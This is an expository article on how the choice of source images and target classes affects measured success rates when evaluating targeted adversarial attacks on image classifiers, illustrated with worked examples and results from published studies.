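# Choosing source images and target classes when evaluating targeted adversarial attacks on image classifiers

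## What a targeted attack benchmark measures

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns each image to one class from a fixed list. An adversarial attack makes the classifier give a wrong answer by altering an image so slightly that a person would still name its contents correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2013. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) reports that by 2020 new papers on adversarial attacks were appearing almost daily, and that there was still no efficient way to protect a network.

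Proving that a network resists every small change to an image is hard, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) points out, so evaluators usually run attacks and count how often they succeed. That count depends on the attack, the network, the images the evaluators picked, and the wrong answers they tried to produce. The choice of wrong answer can matter a great deal. In one of Carlini and Wagner's tests, the same attack on the same network succeeds almost always or almost never, depending only on that choice.

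### Targeted and untargeted attacks

A targeted attack tries to make a classifier give an image one particular wrong label, chosen beforehand, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. For example, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, searched for an image as close as possible to a photograph of a tiger cat that a network would label as a dalmatian. After about 10,000 calls to the network, they had a picture in which people see a cat and no trace of a dog, but which the network still labelled a dalmatian. In an untargeted attack on the same photograph, "bus" or any other label except "tiger cat" would also have counted as success. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defines the two goals formally. If C(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, and y is the true label, an untargeted attack needs an altered image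 x′ with C(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack needs C(x′) = y* for one chosen class y*.

The cat photograph is the source image, and its true class is the source class. Dalmatian is the target class. The two classes form an ordered class pair, because getting a classifier to label cats as dalmatians is a different task from the reverse. An attack instance, which papers often call an "evaluation pair", is one source image attacked towards one target class. The victim model is the classifier under attack.

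In a targeted attack, the wrong class is chosen in advance, whereas in an untargeted attack the search determines it. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, often less accurate way of running a targeted attack towards every wrong class and keeping the closest result. Sometimes the threat model determines the target class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of malware detection, where defenders may care only about malicious programs that are classified as benign. A benchmark of ordinary photographs has no such natural target, so the evaluators have to choose one.

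Making a classifier output a chosen wrong label can be much harder than making it output any wrong label. Carlini and Wagner tested the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the network's gradient, on a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The attack succeeded on 100% of images when any wrong label counted, but on only 2% when they chose the target class at random.

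### Access, distortion and queries

A success rate means little without the conditions of the attack, including what the attacker can see. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees only the scores the model gives each class, and in a decision-based attack, only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the altered image on a surrogate model and applies it to the victim model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, also puts white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

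In a decision-based attack, the attacker has no scores to follow, so they begin with a starting image that the victim model already assigns to the target class. They move it step by step towards the source image while checking that the label stays the same. Brendel and colleagues, for example, used a picture of a dalmatian as the starting image and a picture of a cat as the source image. A targeted test of such an attack therefore requires choosing starting images as well as source images and target classes.

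Papers also measure the size of the change, usually in one of three ways. The l0 distance counts the pixels that differ between the source image and the altered one. Attacks that limit this count are called sparse attacks. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. Carlini and Wagner, who use all three, say none matches human perception perfectly.

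The last condition is the query budget, the largest number of inputs the attacker may submit to the victim model per attack instance. *RamBoAttack* (Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2021) gives practical reasons for a cap: companies that sell access to classifiers limit the rate of queries and can detect long runs of similar images. Budgets matter most for decision-based attacks. On one ImageNet network, Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack used an average of 1.2 million predictions per image to converge, while the white-box attack DeepFool needed about 7 predictions and 37 gradient computations.

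With these conditions fixed, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack instances that reach the target class within the allowed distortion and number of queries. Some papers set no limit on distortion. Carlini and Wagner, for example, counted an attack as successful whenever the classifier assigned the target label, so their own attacks all score 100% and they compare attacks by average distance instead. The argument below is about success rates, but average distances depend on the test set in the same way.

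### The success table

Most of the experiments use one of two datasets. CIFAR-10 has small images in 10 classes, which gives 90 pairs of source and target classes. ImageNet, in the version that attack papers use, has 1,000 classes and so 999,000 pairs. Testing every pair is feasible for ten classes. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) attacked each of 10,000 handwritten digit test images towards all nine wrong digits, for a total of 90,000 attacks. On ImageNet, testing just one image per pair would take 999,000 attacks. Carlini and Wagner used only 100 random target classes when they looked for the easiest and hardest targets there.

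Let p(s,t) be the probability that a given attack, under fixed conditions, turns a random image of source class s into one that the victim model labels t. The values of p(s,t) fill a table with a row for each source class, a column for each target class and an empty diagonal. An evaluator estimates a cell by attacking a sample of images of class s towards t and calculating the fraction that the model then labels t. *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks* (2022) gives the same ratio for a classifier of radio signals with 24 classes, and Papernot and colleagues presented the table for digits. The evaluator must decide in advance whether s includes images that the model misclassifies before the attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on this.

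A published ASR squeezes the whole table into one number. Suppose a test set contains N attack instances, of which n(s,t) belong to the class pair (s,t). The expected success rate is then

ASR = Σ w(s,t) · p(s,t), with w(s,t) = n(s,t) / N,

where the sum runs over all class pairs. The weights w add up to 1 and come entirely from the test set. With equal numbers of images per class and targets drawn uniformly at random, every cell of the CIFAR-10 table has an expected weight of 1/90. Brendel and colleagues instead gave each CIFAR-10 image the next class in the list as its target, which leaves ten cells with weight and eighty with none.

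The formula holds only if the evaluators choose each image's target using nothing about the image except its class. If they choose the incorrect class to which the model assigns the highest probability, the cat images given the target "dog" will be the dog-like ones, and their success rate will overstate p(cat, dog), probably by a good deal. If they try every target on each image and keep the easiest or the hardest, the result is no longer an average of cells. For the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner report 99% success with the easiest target for each image, 51% with a random one and 1% with the hardest.

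The weights matter because success rates differ widely between cells. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reached the target "bicycle" in 95.3% of cases and the target "road" in 14.6% against the same network.

### A three-class example

Suppose a classifier labels images as cat, dog or airplane. According to *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021), a cat image is easier to pass off as a dog than as an airplane. The success probabilities below, for an attack A, are invented to match that intuition.

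| Source class | Target: cat | Target: dog | Target: airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 90% | 30% |
| Dog | 80% | – | 20% |
| Airplane | 50% | 40% | – |

One team takes 100 images of each class and attacks every image towards both wrong classes. That makes 600 attack instances, of which 90 + 30 + 80 + 20 + 50 + 40 = 310 should succeed, so the team reports an ASR of 51.7%.

Another team uses a single target class, airplane, for 100 cat images and 100 dog images to save computing time. It expects 30 + 20 = 50 successes in 200 attack instances, an ASR of 25%. If it had chosen dog as the target class, with 100 cat images and 100 airplane images, the same attack would have had an ASR of 65%.

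Neither team has made a mistake. The gap between their figures comes from how they weighted the entries in the table, not from chance, so testing more images would not close it. In this table, the mix of source images matters less than the choice of target. With random targets, the success rate averages 60% for cats, 50% for dogs and 45% for airplanes, so any mix of these classes would give a result between 45% and 60%. With a single target, the result ranged from 25% to 65% depending on which target was chosen.

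### Three different questions

Carlini and colleagues argue that the reason for an evaluation should decide its method. An evaluation of targeted attacks can have at least three purposes: to measure how strong an attack is on average, to find which of two attacks is stronger, or to measure how robust a model is in the worst case. The same results can serve one purpose well and another badly.

An attack's average strength depends on what is averaged over. Weighting every class pair equally is a convention that seems sensible when nobody knows what an attacker would want, but much less so when somebody does. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) uses 1,000 random ImageNet images with random target classes, arguing that targeted attacks are strictly harder and therefore a more meaningful test of an attack. Estimating an average does not require testing all 999,000 class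 pairs. Carlini and colleagues say that a few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough for average-case robustness.

For a comparison of two attacks, both should face the same attack instances. Brendel and colleagues took this precaution on ImageNet, where they drew target classes at random but kept them the same for both attacks. It removes one source of unfairness, yet the winner can still depend on the weights. Suppose a rival attack B has these success probabilities, again invented:

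| Source class | Target: cat | Target: dog | Target: airplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | – | 70% | 45% |
| Dog | 60% | – | 35% |
| Airplane | 45% | 40% | – |

Attack B scores 49.2% over all six class pairs, slightly below A, but with airplane as the only target it scores 40% and beats A by 15 points. The ranking of two attacks stays the same however the pairs are weighted only if one attack does at least as well as the other on every pair.

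Such reversals occur in real data. On CIFAR-10 under the l∞ distance, Carlini and Wagner's attack and the iterative gradient sign method, which takes many small gradient steps, both succeed every time, so the better attack is the one with the smaller average distance. With the easiest target for each image, the iterative method is better, averaging 0.0078 against 0.0092 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. With random targets it is slightly worse, at 0.014 against 0.013, and with the hardest target it is clearly worse, at 0.023 against 0.019.

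Worst-case robustness is a property of the model, and it counts an image as safe only if an attacker can't reach any wrong class. The terms can be confusing because Carlini and Wagner use "worst case" for the target that is hardest for the attacker. A defender's worst case is the easiest target, which they call the "best case".

Even when every cell is exact, the success table does not show what share of images an attack can push into some wrong class, because it does not record whether attacks toward different targets succeed on the same images. In the first table, A turns 50% of airplanes into cats and 40% into dogs. The share of airplanes it can push into either class is 50% if the second group lies wholly inside the first, and 90% if the groups do not overlap. Across all three classes, with equal numbers of images in each, the share is between 73.3% and 96.7%. The targeted average of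 51.7% is well below this range. An evaluator needs to keep the results for each image to find the true figure.

Sampling is also a poor way to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion. Evaluators therefore search for failures deliberately, but on ImageNet they cannot search everywhere. The targeted attacks in AutoAttack, a widely used suite, try only nine of the 1,000 classes as targets for each image. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) shows two images on which AutoAttack fails but another attack succeeds by targeting a class that the model had ranked 18th for one image and 52nd for the other. A model's score can thus overstate its robustness because the evaluation did not try the right target.

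A test that uses only random targets is even easier for a defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* notes that untargeted attacks are harder to defend against than targeted ones, and *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) applies the point to a training method whose inventors had claimed robustness on ImageNet against targeted attacks only. Even that narrower claim failed when an attack with random target classes, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255 of its range, succeeded on 98.6% of images.

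## Rules for choosing the target class

Evaluating targeted attacks on ordinary photographs requires a rule for assigning a target class to each source image. The rule determines how much each pair of source and target classes counts toward the final success rate. It also affects how much computation the evaluation takes, because each extra target for an image requires another full run of the attack. The main options are a random wrong class, the next class in the dataset's list, every wrong class, the easiest or hardest wrong class, and the class with the lowest score. Papers on transfer attacks also use fixed target lists and confidence rankings, which a later section covers.

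### A random wrong class

Carlini and Wagner's "average case" draws the target uniformly at random from the wrong labels. This rule needs only one attack per image, and any pair of source and target classes can occur. If each class has the same number of images, all pairs have the same expected weight, so redrawing the targets changes the result only by chance.

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019), which introduced a decision-based attack of that name, follows this rule. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it uses 1,000 correctly classified test images, split evenly among the classes. It gives each image one random target class and a random test image of that class as the starting image. Every attack in the comparison uses the same target and starting image. According to Vo and colleagues, the paper on Sign-OPT, a rival attack, also chose its CIFAR-10 targets at random.

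A random draw can miss pairs, and the expected number is easy to calculate. Suppose each attack instance falls with equal probability on any of the 90 CIFAR-10 pairs. A given pair escapes one draw with probability 89/90 and escapes N independent draws with probability (89/90)^N. The expected number of untested pairs is therefore

90 × (89/90)^N.

With 100 images, the expected number of untested pairs is about 29, so almost a third of the success table stays empty. Taking exactly ten images from each class lowers that number only to about 28. With 1,000 images, it is about 0.001.

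Measuring the success rate for one pair of source and target classes accurately takes many attack instances. A set of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images gives each pair about 11, and a success rate based on 11 attempts can have a standard error of 15 percentage points. Such a test set is good enough for the overall average but gives only a rough estimate for a single pair, such as cat images attacked towards dog.

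The share of class pairs that random targets cover falls sharply as the number of classes grows. On CIFAR-100, 1,000 images with random targets cover about 956 of the 9,900 pairs. On ImageNet, 1,000 attack instances cover at most 0.1% of the 999,000 pairs, and about 368 of the 1,000 classes are never targets. *HopSkipJumpAttack* uses only 100 images from ten randomly selected classes in its ImageNet test, so it covers at most 0.01% of the pairs. The other 990 classes never appear as a source, which alone excludes 99% of the pairs, whatever targets are chosen.

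Testing only a small share of the possible source-target pairs does not bias an average if the pairs are a random sample. The ten source classes are a bigger concern than the 100 targets, because one unusual source class affects a tenth of the results.

Random targets also make it easier to compare results across papers. *HopSkipJumpAttack* compares its CIFAR-10 results with an average l2 distance of 0.33 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is their figure for random targets. Using their figure for the hardest targets, 0.51, would have made the newer attack look better. The comparison is still loose because the two papers attack different networks and one reports medians while the other reports means.

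### The next label

The next-label rule gives an image of class y the target (y + 1) mod K, where K is the number of classes, so the last class gets the first as its target. Brendel and colleagues used it on 1,000 randomly drawn images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner had used it a year earlier, but only to pick the examples in their opening illustration. Vo and colleagues list two later papers that applied it to CIFAR-10.

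Its appeal is that anyone can reproduce the targets without a random seed or a published list. In the usual numbering of the CIFAR-10 classes, it produces these ten pairs:

- airplane → automobile
- automobile → bird
- bird → cat
- cat → deer
- deer → dog
- dog → frog
- frog → horse
- horse → ship
- ship → truck
- truck → airplane

The rule tests only ten source-target pairs, no matter how many images are used. A tally of targets still looks balanced because, with equal numbers of images per class, each class is the target exactly a tenth of the time. The rule never tests any pair in both directions, and it omits cat and dog, automobile and truck, deer and horse, and airplane and bird in both directions.

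This could bias the result in either direction. CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and four vehicle classes. Eight of the ten pairs above stay within animals or within vehicles, compared with 42 of all 90 pairs. If turning an animal into a vehicle is harder than turning it into another animal, the rule makes an attack look stronger than it is on average. Leaving out lookalikes such as cat and dog has the opposite effect. We cannot tell from the ten pairs which effect is larger.

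Testing only ten of the ninety class pairs can change the ranking when two attacks are close. On CIFAR-10, Brendel and colleagues scored each attack by its median squared l2 distance, divided by the number of values in the image. Carlini and Wagner's attack scored 0.000030 and the Boundary Attack 0.000033. That gap is only 10%, so including the other eighty pairs could easily reverse the order.

On MNIST, the next-label rule assigns every 7 the target 8, so a test that uses it cannot show whether 7 → 6 is hard. Carlini and Wagner show their attacks on every pair of digits and single out 7 → 6 as the worst result under both the l0 and l∞ distances. Under l2, it is one of the few cases where the change is visible. They show only one image of each digit, so this is weak evidence about sevens in general.

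Vo and colleagues object to both random targets and the next-label rule because either can miss the source-target pairs that are hardest to attack. This objection seems decisive against the next-label rule, but its strength against random targets depends on the size of the test. It is serious with 100 CIFAR-10 images. With 1,000 images, hardly any pair goes untested, and the remaining problem is that some pairs get more images than others. Vo and colleagues propose a balanced set instead, with equal numbers of images and targets for each source class.

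A simple change also repairs the next-label rule while keeping it convenient. The evaluator gives the first image of each class the target y + 1, the second y + 2, and so on up to y + 9, then starts again. Nine images per class then cover each of the 90 source-target pairs once, still with one attack per image.

### Every wrong class, or only the easiest or hardest

The most thorough rule is to attack each image towards all K − 1 wrong classes. Papernot and colleagues did this on digits, and Vo and colleagues later did it on CIFAR-10. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 test images from each of the ten classes, which gave 90,000 instances per attack. With up to 50,000 queries allowed per instance, one attack could take 4.5 billion queries. On ImageNet, the same budget with only one image per class would allow about 50 billion.

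Attacking every wrong class lets the evaluator fill in the whole success table and see which targets are within reach of the same image. It is less useful for estimating an overall average. On CIFAR-10, 900 attacks could cover 900 images with one random target each, or 100 images with all nine targets. Both designs give each pair of source and target classes ten attempts on average. But nine results from one image are likely to be related, because an image that the model barely classifies correctly may be easy to push toward several classes. The 900 images will therefore usually give a steadier average. Attacking every wrong class is better for comparing one target class with another, because both can be tested on the same images, apart from those that belong to either class.

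Carlini and Wagner also attack every wrong class for their "best case" and "worst case", but keep only the easiest or the hardest result for each image. The best-case success rate is the share of images for which the attack reached at least one wrong class, and the worst-case rate is the share for which it reached all of them. On MNIST, the fast gradient sign method's success rate is 100% in the best case, 42% with random targets and 0% in the worst case, much the same spread as on CIFAR-10.

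For Carlini and Wagner's own attacks, which always succeed, the choice shows in the mean distances:

| Dataset and distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, l2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, l2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, l0 (pixels) | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

Reaching the hardest target class takes about three times the l2 distance of reaching the easiest on CIFAR-10, and about seven times on ImageNet. The hardest target on ImageNet also requires changing more than 100 times as many pixels as the easiest.

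Mistakes the model makes before any attack affect best-case results, which use the easiest target for each image. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right on only 80% of images, the best case needs no change to the other 20%. They therefore used 1,000 ImageNet images that the victim model classified correctly. The easiest target for an image also depends on the attack, so two attacks' best-case scores may be for different targets. These scores are reasonable for measuring what an attacker with a free choice of target could do, but they do not show which attack is better for a given image and target.

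The 100 random target classes that Carlini and Wagner used on ImageNet only approximate the two extremes, and the approximation errs in a known direction. The easiest of 999 targets has only about a 10% chance of being in a random sample of 100. If all 999 are ranked from easiest to hardest, the easiest one in the sample has an expected rank of

(999 + 1) / (100 + 1) ≈ 9.9.

The sampled "best case" is therefore typically about the tenth easiest target, and the sampled "worst case" about the tenth hardest. Both are closer to the average than the true extremes, so the real gap between best and worst case on ImageNet is probably wider than the table shows.

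### The least likely class

Another way to look for a hard target is to choose the class that the victim model scores lowest on the unaltered image. This takes one prediction and one attack per image, so it needs less computation than trying every class.

Evidence on how well the substitute works is harder to find than it first appears. In Carlini and Wagner's ImageNet results table, the column for the hardest targets is headed "Least Likely" and the one for the easiest is headed "Untargeted", but their text twice describes both as approximations from 100 random targets. The headings are probably loose labels. If so, the distance of 2.22 belongs to the hardest of 100 sampled classes and is not a measurement for the least likely class.

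The class with the lowest score is not necessarily the hardest to target, because the score describes the model's output only at the original image, while the difficulty of an attack depends on how far away the target region is. With 1,000 classes, the lowest scores may also be so close together that the choice among them is nearly arbitrary.

Coverage is also unpredictable because it depends on the model. Two cat photographs can receive different targets, and one unusual class could become the target for a large share of the test set, so an evaluator has to count the pairs afterwards to determine the coverage. The rule is fair for comparing attacks on one model, since they all use the same targets. It is less suitable for comparing models, because each model produces its own list of targets, and a difference in success rates could reflect the targets as well as the models' robustness.

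### Three kinds of repetition

"The targets repeat" can mean that attack instances share a target class, a class pair or a starting image. Each kind of repetition has different effects, and counting one kind does not show how often the others occur.

Any CIFAR-10 test with more than ten attack instances must repeat a target class. With 1,000 images split equally among the classes, the next-label rule uses each target 100 times, and random selection does so on average. But the next-label rule covers only ten of the 90 possible source-target pairs, with 100 images each, while random selection spreads the images over all 90, with about 11 each. Estimating a pair's success rate requires repeating that pair with new images, but the repeats are a problem when they replace other pairs that the evaluator meant to average over.

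Starting images matter only for decision-based attacks. Two attacks with dog as the target class can start from the same photograph of a dog or from different ones. Giving every attack method being compared the same starting image, as in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, does no harm, but reusing one starting image for many source images is riskier. Vo and colleagues describe a general protocol in which each target class has its own starting image, chosen from a pool. With one starting image per class, a full CIFAR-10 test would start 9,000 attacks from the same photograph of a dog. If those attacks performed poorly, nobody could tell whether dog was a hard target class or the photograph was a poor starting point.

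Many attacks make random choices, so rerunning the same attack instance can give a different result. In an untargeted test, Brendel and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack ten times on one image, and it settled on essentially two different solutions at similar distances from the original. Reruns measure the attack's randomness but add no new images or class pairs, so counting them as extra attack instances would make a test set look larger than it is.

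### Cost and coverage compared

The table assumes 1,000 source images, in equal numbers per class.

| Rule | Attacks per image | CIFAR-10 pairs tested | ImageNet pairs tested | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong class | 1 | Almost certainly all 90 | At most 0.1% | How strong is the attack on average? |
| Next label | 1 | 10 | 0.1%, always the same pairs | How strong is the attack on one fixed set of pairs? |
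| Least likely class | 1, plus one prediction | Depends on the model | At most 0.1% | How strong is the attack towards the lowest-scoring class? |
| Every wrong class | 9 on CIFAR-10, 999 on ImageNet | 90 | All | Which pairs are easy and which are hard? |
| Easiest wrong class | 9 on CIFAR-10, 999 on ImageNet (or 100 sampled) | 90, with one result kept per image | All (about 10% if sampled) | Can the attack reach at least one wrong class? |
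| Hardest wrong class | 9 on CIFAR-10, 999 on ImageNet (or 100 sampled) | 90, with one result kept per image | All (about 10% if sampled) | Can the attack reach every wrong class? |

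## How difficulty varies between target classes and class pairs

Success rates differ greatly between target classes for some attacks and hardly at all for others. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, which reported the "bicycle" and "road" results on CIFAR-100, has some of the clearest recent figures.

### One attack, different targets

This transfer attack computes one noise pattern for each target class and adds it to every image. Its surrogate is CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. The pattern can change each pixel value by up to 32/255 of its range. The researchers tested five targets on CIFAR-100 and five on ImageNet, evenly spaced in each dataset's class numbering, so they probably did not choose the targets for being easy or hard.

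The CIFAR-100 success rates, in percent, are below. Each row appears to be an average over several networks of the same family, as in the paper's CIFAR-10 results, where the ResNet number covers four ResNets of different sizes.

| Network family | Road | Cup | Motorcycle | Tiger | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 14.6 | 65.3 | 82.4 | 87.0 | 95.3 |
| VGG | 26.5 | 75.8 | 87.1 | 80.5 | 90.9 |
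| MobileNet | 15.5 | 79.9 | 83.9 | 91.5 | 95.6 |
| ShuffleNet | 21.2 | 63.7 | 80.5 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| RepVGG | 25.6 | 71.7 | 88.7 | 90.4 | 94.8 |
| ViT | 93.1 | 97.9 | 90.2 | 95.2 | 97.4 |
| Swin | 87.1 | 96.3 | 92.5 | 95.2 | 96.2 |

"Road" is by far the hardest target on the first five families, which are convolutional networks and scan an image with small filters. It is not especially hard on ViT and Swin, which are transformers and relate patches of the image to one another. Every network received the same "road" pattern, so the gap of about 70 points must come from differences between the networks.

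The study cannot isolate the effect of the transformer design. The researchers fine-tuned ViT and Swin from pretrained weights, and these networks classify more than 90% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 70–77% for the convolutional networks. The CLIP model used in the attack is also a vision transformer, which may help the attack's patterns work on other transformers.

On ImageNet, one target is hard everywhere:

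| Network family | Hen | Labrador retriever | Amphibious vehicle | Jeans | Sombrero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 77.2 | 38.8 | 75.1 | 75.4 | 79.2 |
| VGG | 65.8 | 17.1 | 72.0 | 85.2 | 83.0 |
| MobileNet | 85.1 | 24.9 | 72.8 | 74.1 | 71.4 |
| ShuffleNet | 75.4 | 20.1 | 63.3 | 41.5 | 56.7 |
| DenseNet | 80.1 | 22.9 | 80.2 | 88.9 | 88.2 |
| ViT | 63.4 | 18.6 | 39.5 | 44.5 | 59.0 |
| Swin | 40.8 | 18.3 | 47.7 | 59.6 | 45.8 |

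"Labrador retriever" has the lowest success rate in all seven families, including transformers, but the easiest target is "hen" for three families, "jeans" for three and "sombrero" for one.

"Labrador retriever" may be a hard target partly because ImageNet has many other dog breeds. Its average success rate rises from 23.0% to 63.4% if an attack counts as successful whenever the target is among the model's five highest-scoring classes, as we would expect if the pattern often makes an image look like a dog but the network picks another breed. But the Labrador still has the lowest score of the five targets in every family, so near misses don't fully explain the difficulty.

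On CIFAR-10, the averages for five targets ranged only from 90.1% for "dog" to 98.5% for "truck", and the paper concludes that the attack is robust to the choice of target. The "road" result shows that this conclusion carries over poorly to a dataset with more classes. Five targets are also too few to show how common hard classes are, since finding one hard class among five gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 72% for the true share.

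### Earlier measurements of class pairs

The CLIP tables average over source images, so they cannot show whether "road" is easier to reach from some classes than from others. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) examines individual pairs. Its score-based attack uses an evolutionary algorithm to find a single pixel in each image, which it can change to any colour.

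For each of three networks, one study attacked 500 random images from a version of the CIFAR-10 test set published on Kaggle, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image. The attacks reached their targets in 19.8% of cases on AllConv, 23.2% on Network in Network and 17.1% on VGG16.

Su and colleagues plotted the number of successes for each class pair as a heat map. The attack turned cats into dogs much more easily than into automobiles. The maps were roughly symmetric, so if many images of class A could become class B, about as many of class B could become class A. The exceptions differed between networks. They included "deer" on AllConv and "ship" on Network in Network, where ship images were easy to turn into other classes but other images were hard to turn into ships.

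The networks already misclassified some of the Kaggle images before the attack. A cat mistaken for a dog may therefore have counted as a success, and such mistakes are most likely between similar classes. Su and colleagues then repeated the targeted test with 300 correctly classified images from the original CIFAR-10 test set. Dog and cat still stood out, so prior mistakes cannot account for that result.

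The evidence for symmetry in this second test is weaker than it looks on the maps. Success rates were only 3.6% to 6.0%, or 96 to 162 successes per network, an average of one to two per class pair. That is enough to identify a very vulnerable pair. It also revealed one asymmetric pair, since attacks often turned ships into airplanes in the classifier's output but rarely did the reverse. For most other pairs, similar counts in both directions may only mean that both were close to zero.

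Swapping the source and target classes can greatly change an attack's success rate. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), an attack on handwritten digits used the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change. It turned 9s into 7s 94.4% of the time, but 7s into 9s only 20.8% of the time. Turning a 1 into an 8 or a 2 was much easier than turning it into a 0 or a 6.

*Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (Kotyan and Vargas, 2019) splits its results by source class for two CIFAR-10 attacks, one limited by l0 distance and one by l∞ distance. The study covers seven networks and three defences. Bird and cat images were easier to attack than frog and truck images under both limits. But the attacks were untargeted, so the result only concerns how easily images can be moved out of their original class. The sample was 100 random images, or about ten per class, so a success rate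 near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points.

In a much larger study, *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Pintor and colleagues (2021) examined which classes models assigned to altered images. They started with 19,025 images that all seven of their models classified correctly, and used two attacks to produce 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled a model other than the one used to make them. About 71% were classified as one of the five classes that the model had scored highest for the original image. (The paper also gives a count of 215,717, which would be nearly 75%.) Only four of those five classes are wrong, so a wrong class chosen at random would be among them about 0.4% of the time.

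Most examples also stayed within a family of related classes. Of those made from canine images, 84.6% became another canine class. ImageNet has 130 canine classes, so a random wrong class would be canine 12.9% of the time. The figure for felines was lower, at 51.3%, but it was a larger multiple of the chance rate, which is only 1.2% because there are just 13 feline classes. These results show where images tend to end up when any wrong class counts as success, but they don't measure how hard it would be to push a dog image into a class far from all dogs.

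### Similar classes help, up to a point

The most popular explanation is that a targeted attack is easier when the source and target classes are similar. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (Filus and Cruz-Duarte, 2025) tested this directly. It used language models to find the most and least similar class name for each ImageNet class, then attacked the same images with each of the two as the target. The images came from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks, and the attacks were run on three convolutional networks.

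The table below gives success rates in percent, with similarity measured using CLIP. The first number in each cell is for the most similar target and the second is for the least similar.

| Attack | EfficientNetV2-B0 | MobileNetV2 | ResNet50V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | 28 / 1 | 47 / 9 | 26 / 1 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 27 / 1 | 19 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients from queries | 20 / 0 | 36 / 1 | 23 / 0 |
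| Momentum iterative method | 99 / 97 | 100 / 100 | 94 / 80 |
| Projected gradient descent | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 99 / 99 |

The first three attacks occasionally reached a target class similar to the original, but almost never a dissimilar one. With the fast gradient sign method and SPSA, about 90% of images still changed label whichever target was used.

For projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps along the gradient, the choice of target class makes no visible difference. This may only mean that the test was too easy, since the attack reached 100% success. Carlini and Wagner's tests also reached 100%, yet on ImageNet the hardest targets required perturbations several times as large as the easiest. Their attack does much worse in this table, probably because Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran it with light settings.

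Using the same images for both targets rules out differences between source images as the cause of the gap. It does not prove that similarity is the cause, because a few unusual classes could be the least similar to many source classes. If those classes are hard to reach from any source, the test could not separate the effect of a hard target from the effect of dissimilarity. Attacking the same targets from classes that resemble them would check for this.

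Other evidence that similarity makes targeted attacks easier is weaker. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) reports that turning one dog breed into another was easier than turning perfume into a padlock, but it tested only a couple of randomly chosen pairs. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) studied attacks on 12 models that take both images and text. On all 12, the source and target images were slightly more similar, as measured by CLIP, in successful attacks than in failed ones. The paper treats this only as an association, because it grouped the attacks by outcome afterwards and never varied similarity itself.

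Similarity between classes can also make a targeted attack harder. The attack in *Unrestricted Adversarial Samples Based on Non-semantic Feature Clusters Substitution* (2022) replaces an image's style with that of the target class. It succeeded more than 90% of the time for targets such as frog and deer, but only about 50% for cat and dog. According to the paper, this is because frogs and deer have distinctive styles, while the styles of cats and dogs resemble those of other classes.

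These results are consistent if resemblance has two effects. Resemblance to the source class makes a target easier to reach because the image needs less change, while resemblance to many other classes makes it harder because the classifier may assign the altered image to one of them first. Cat and dog are an easy pair for the one-pixel attack, yet each can be a poor target for an attack that must make images of every class look unmistakably like a cat or a dog. Classes similar to the Labrador could cause the same problem.

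### Distance to the boundary

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one per class, and the decision boundary is where the label changes. Kotyan and Vargas suggest that some classes are easier to attack because their boundaries with other classes are closer. A simple linear classifier shows what this involves. Suppose it gives class k the score z_k(x) = w_k · x + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. For an image x of class s, the smallest l2 change that brings the score of target t level with that of s is

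d = (z_s(x) − z_t(x)) / ‖w_s − w_t‖.

The denominator is the same for s → t as for t → s, but the numerator depends on how confidently the model classifies the image. Suppose the model scores a typical seven 6 points higher for "7" than for "9", and a typical nine only 2 points higher for "9" than for "7". If the denominator is 2, the seven has to move a distance of 3 and the nine a distance of 1. The boundary between two classes can therefore be much easier to cross in one direction than in the other, as with the real sevens and nines. Similarity between class names is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain this difference.

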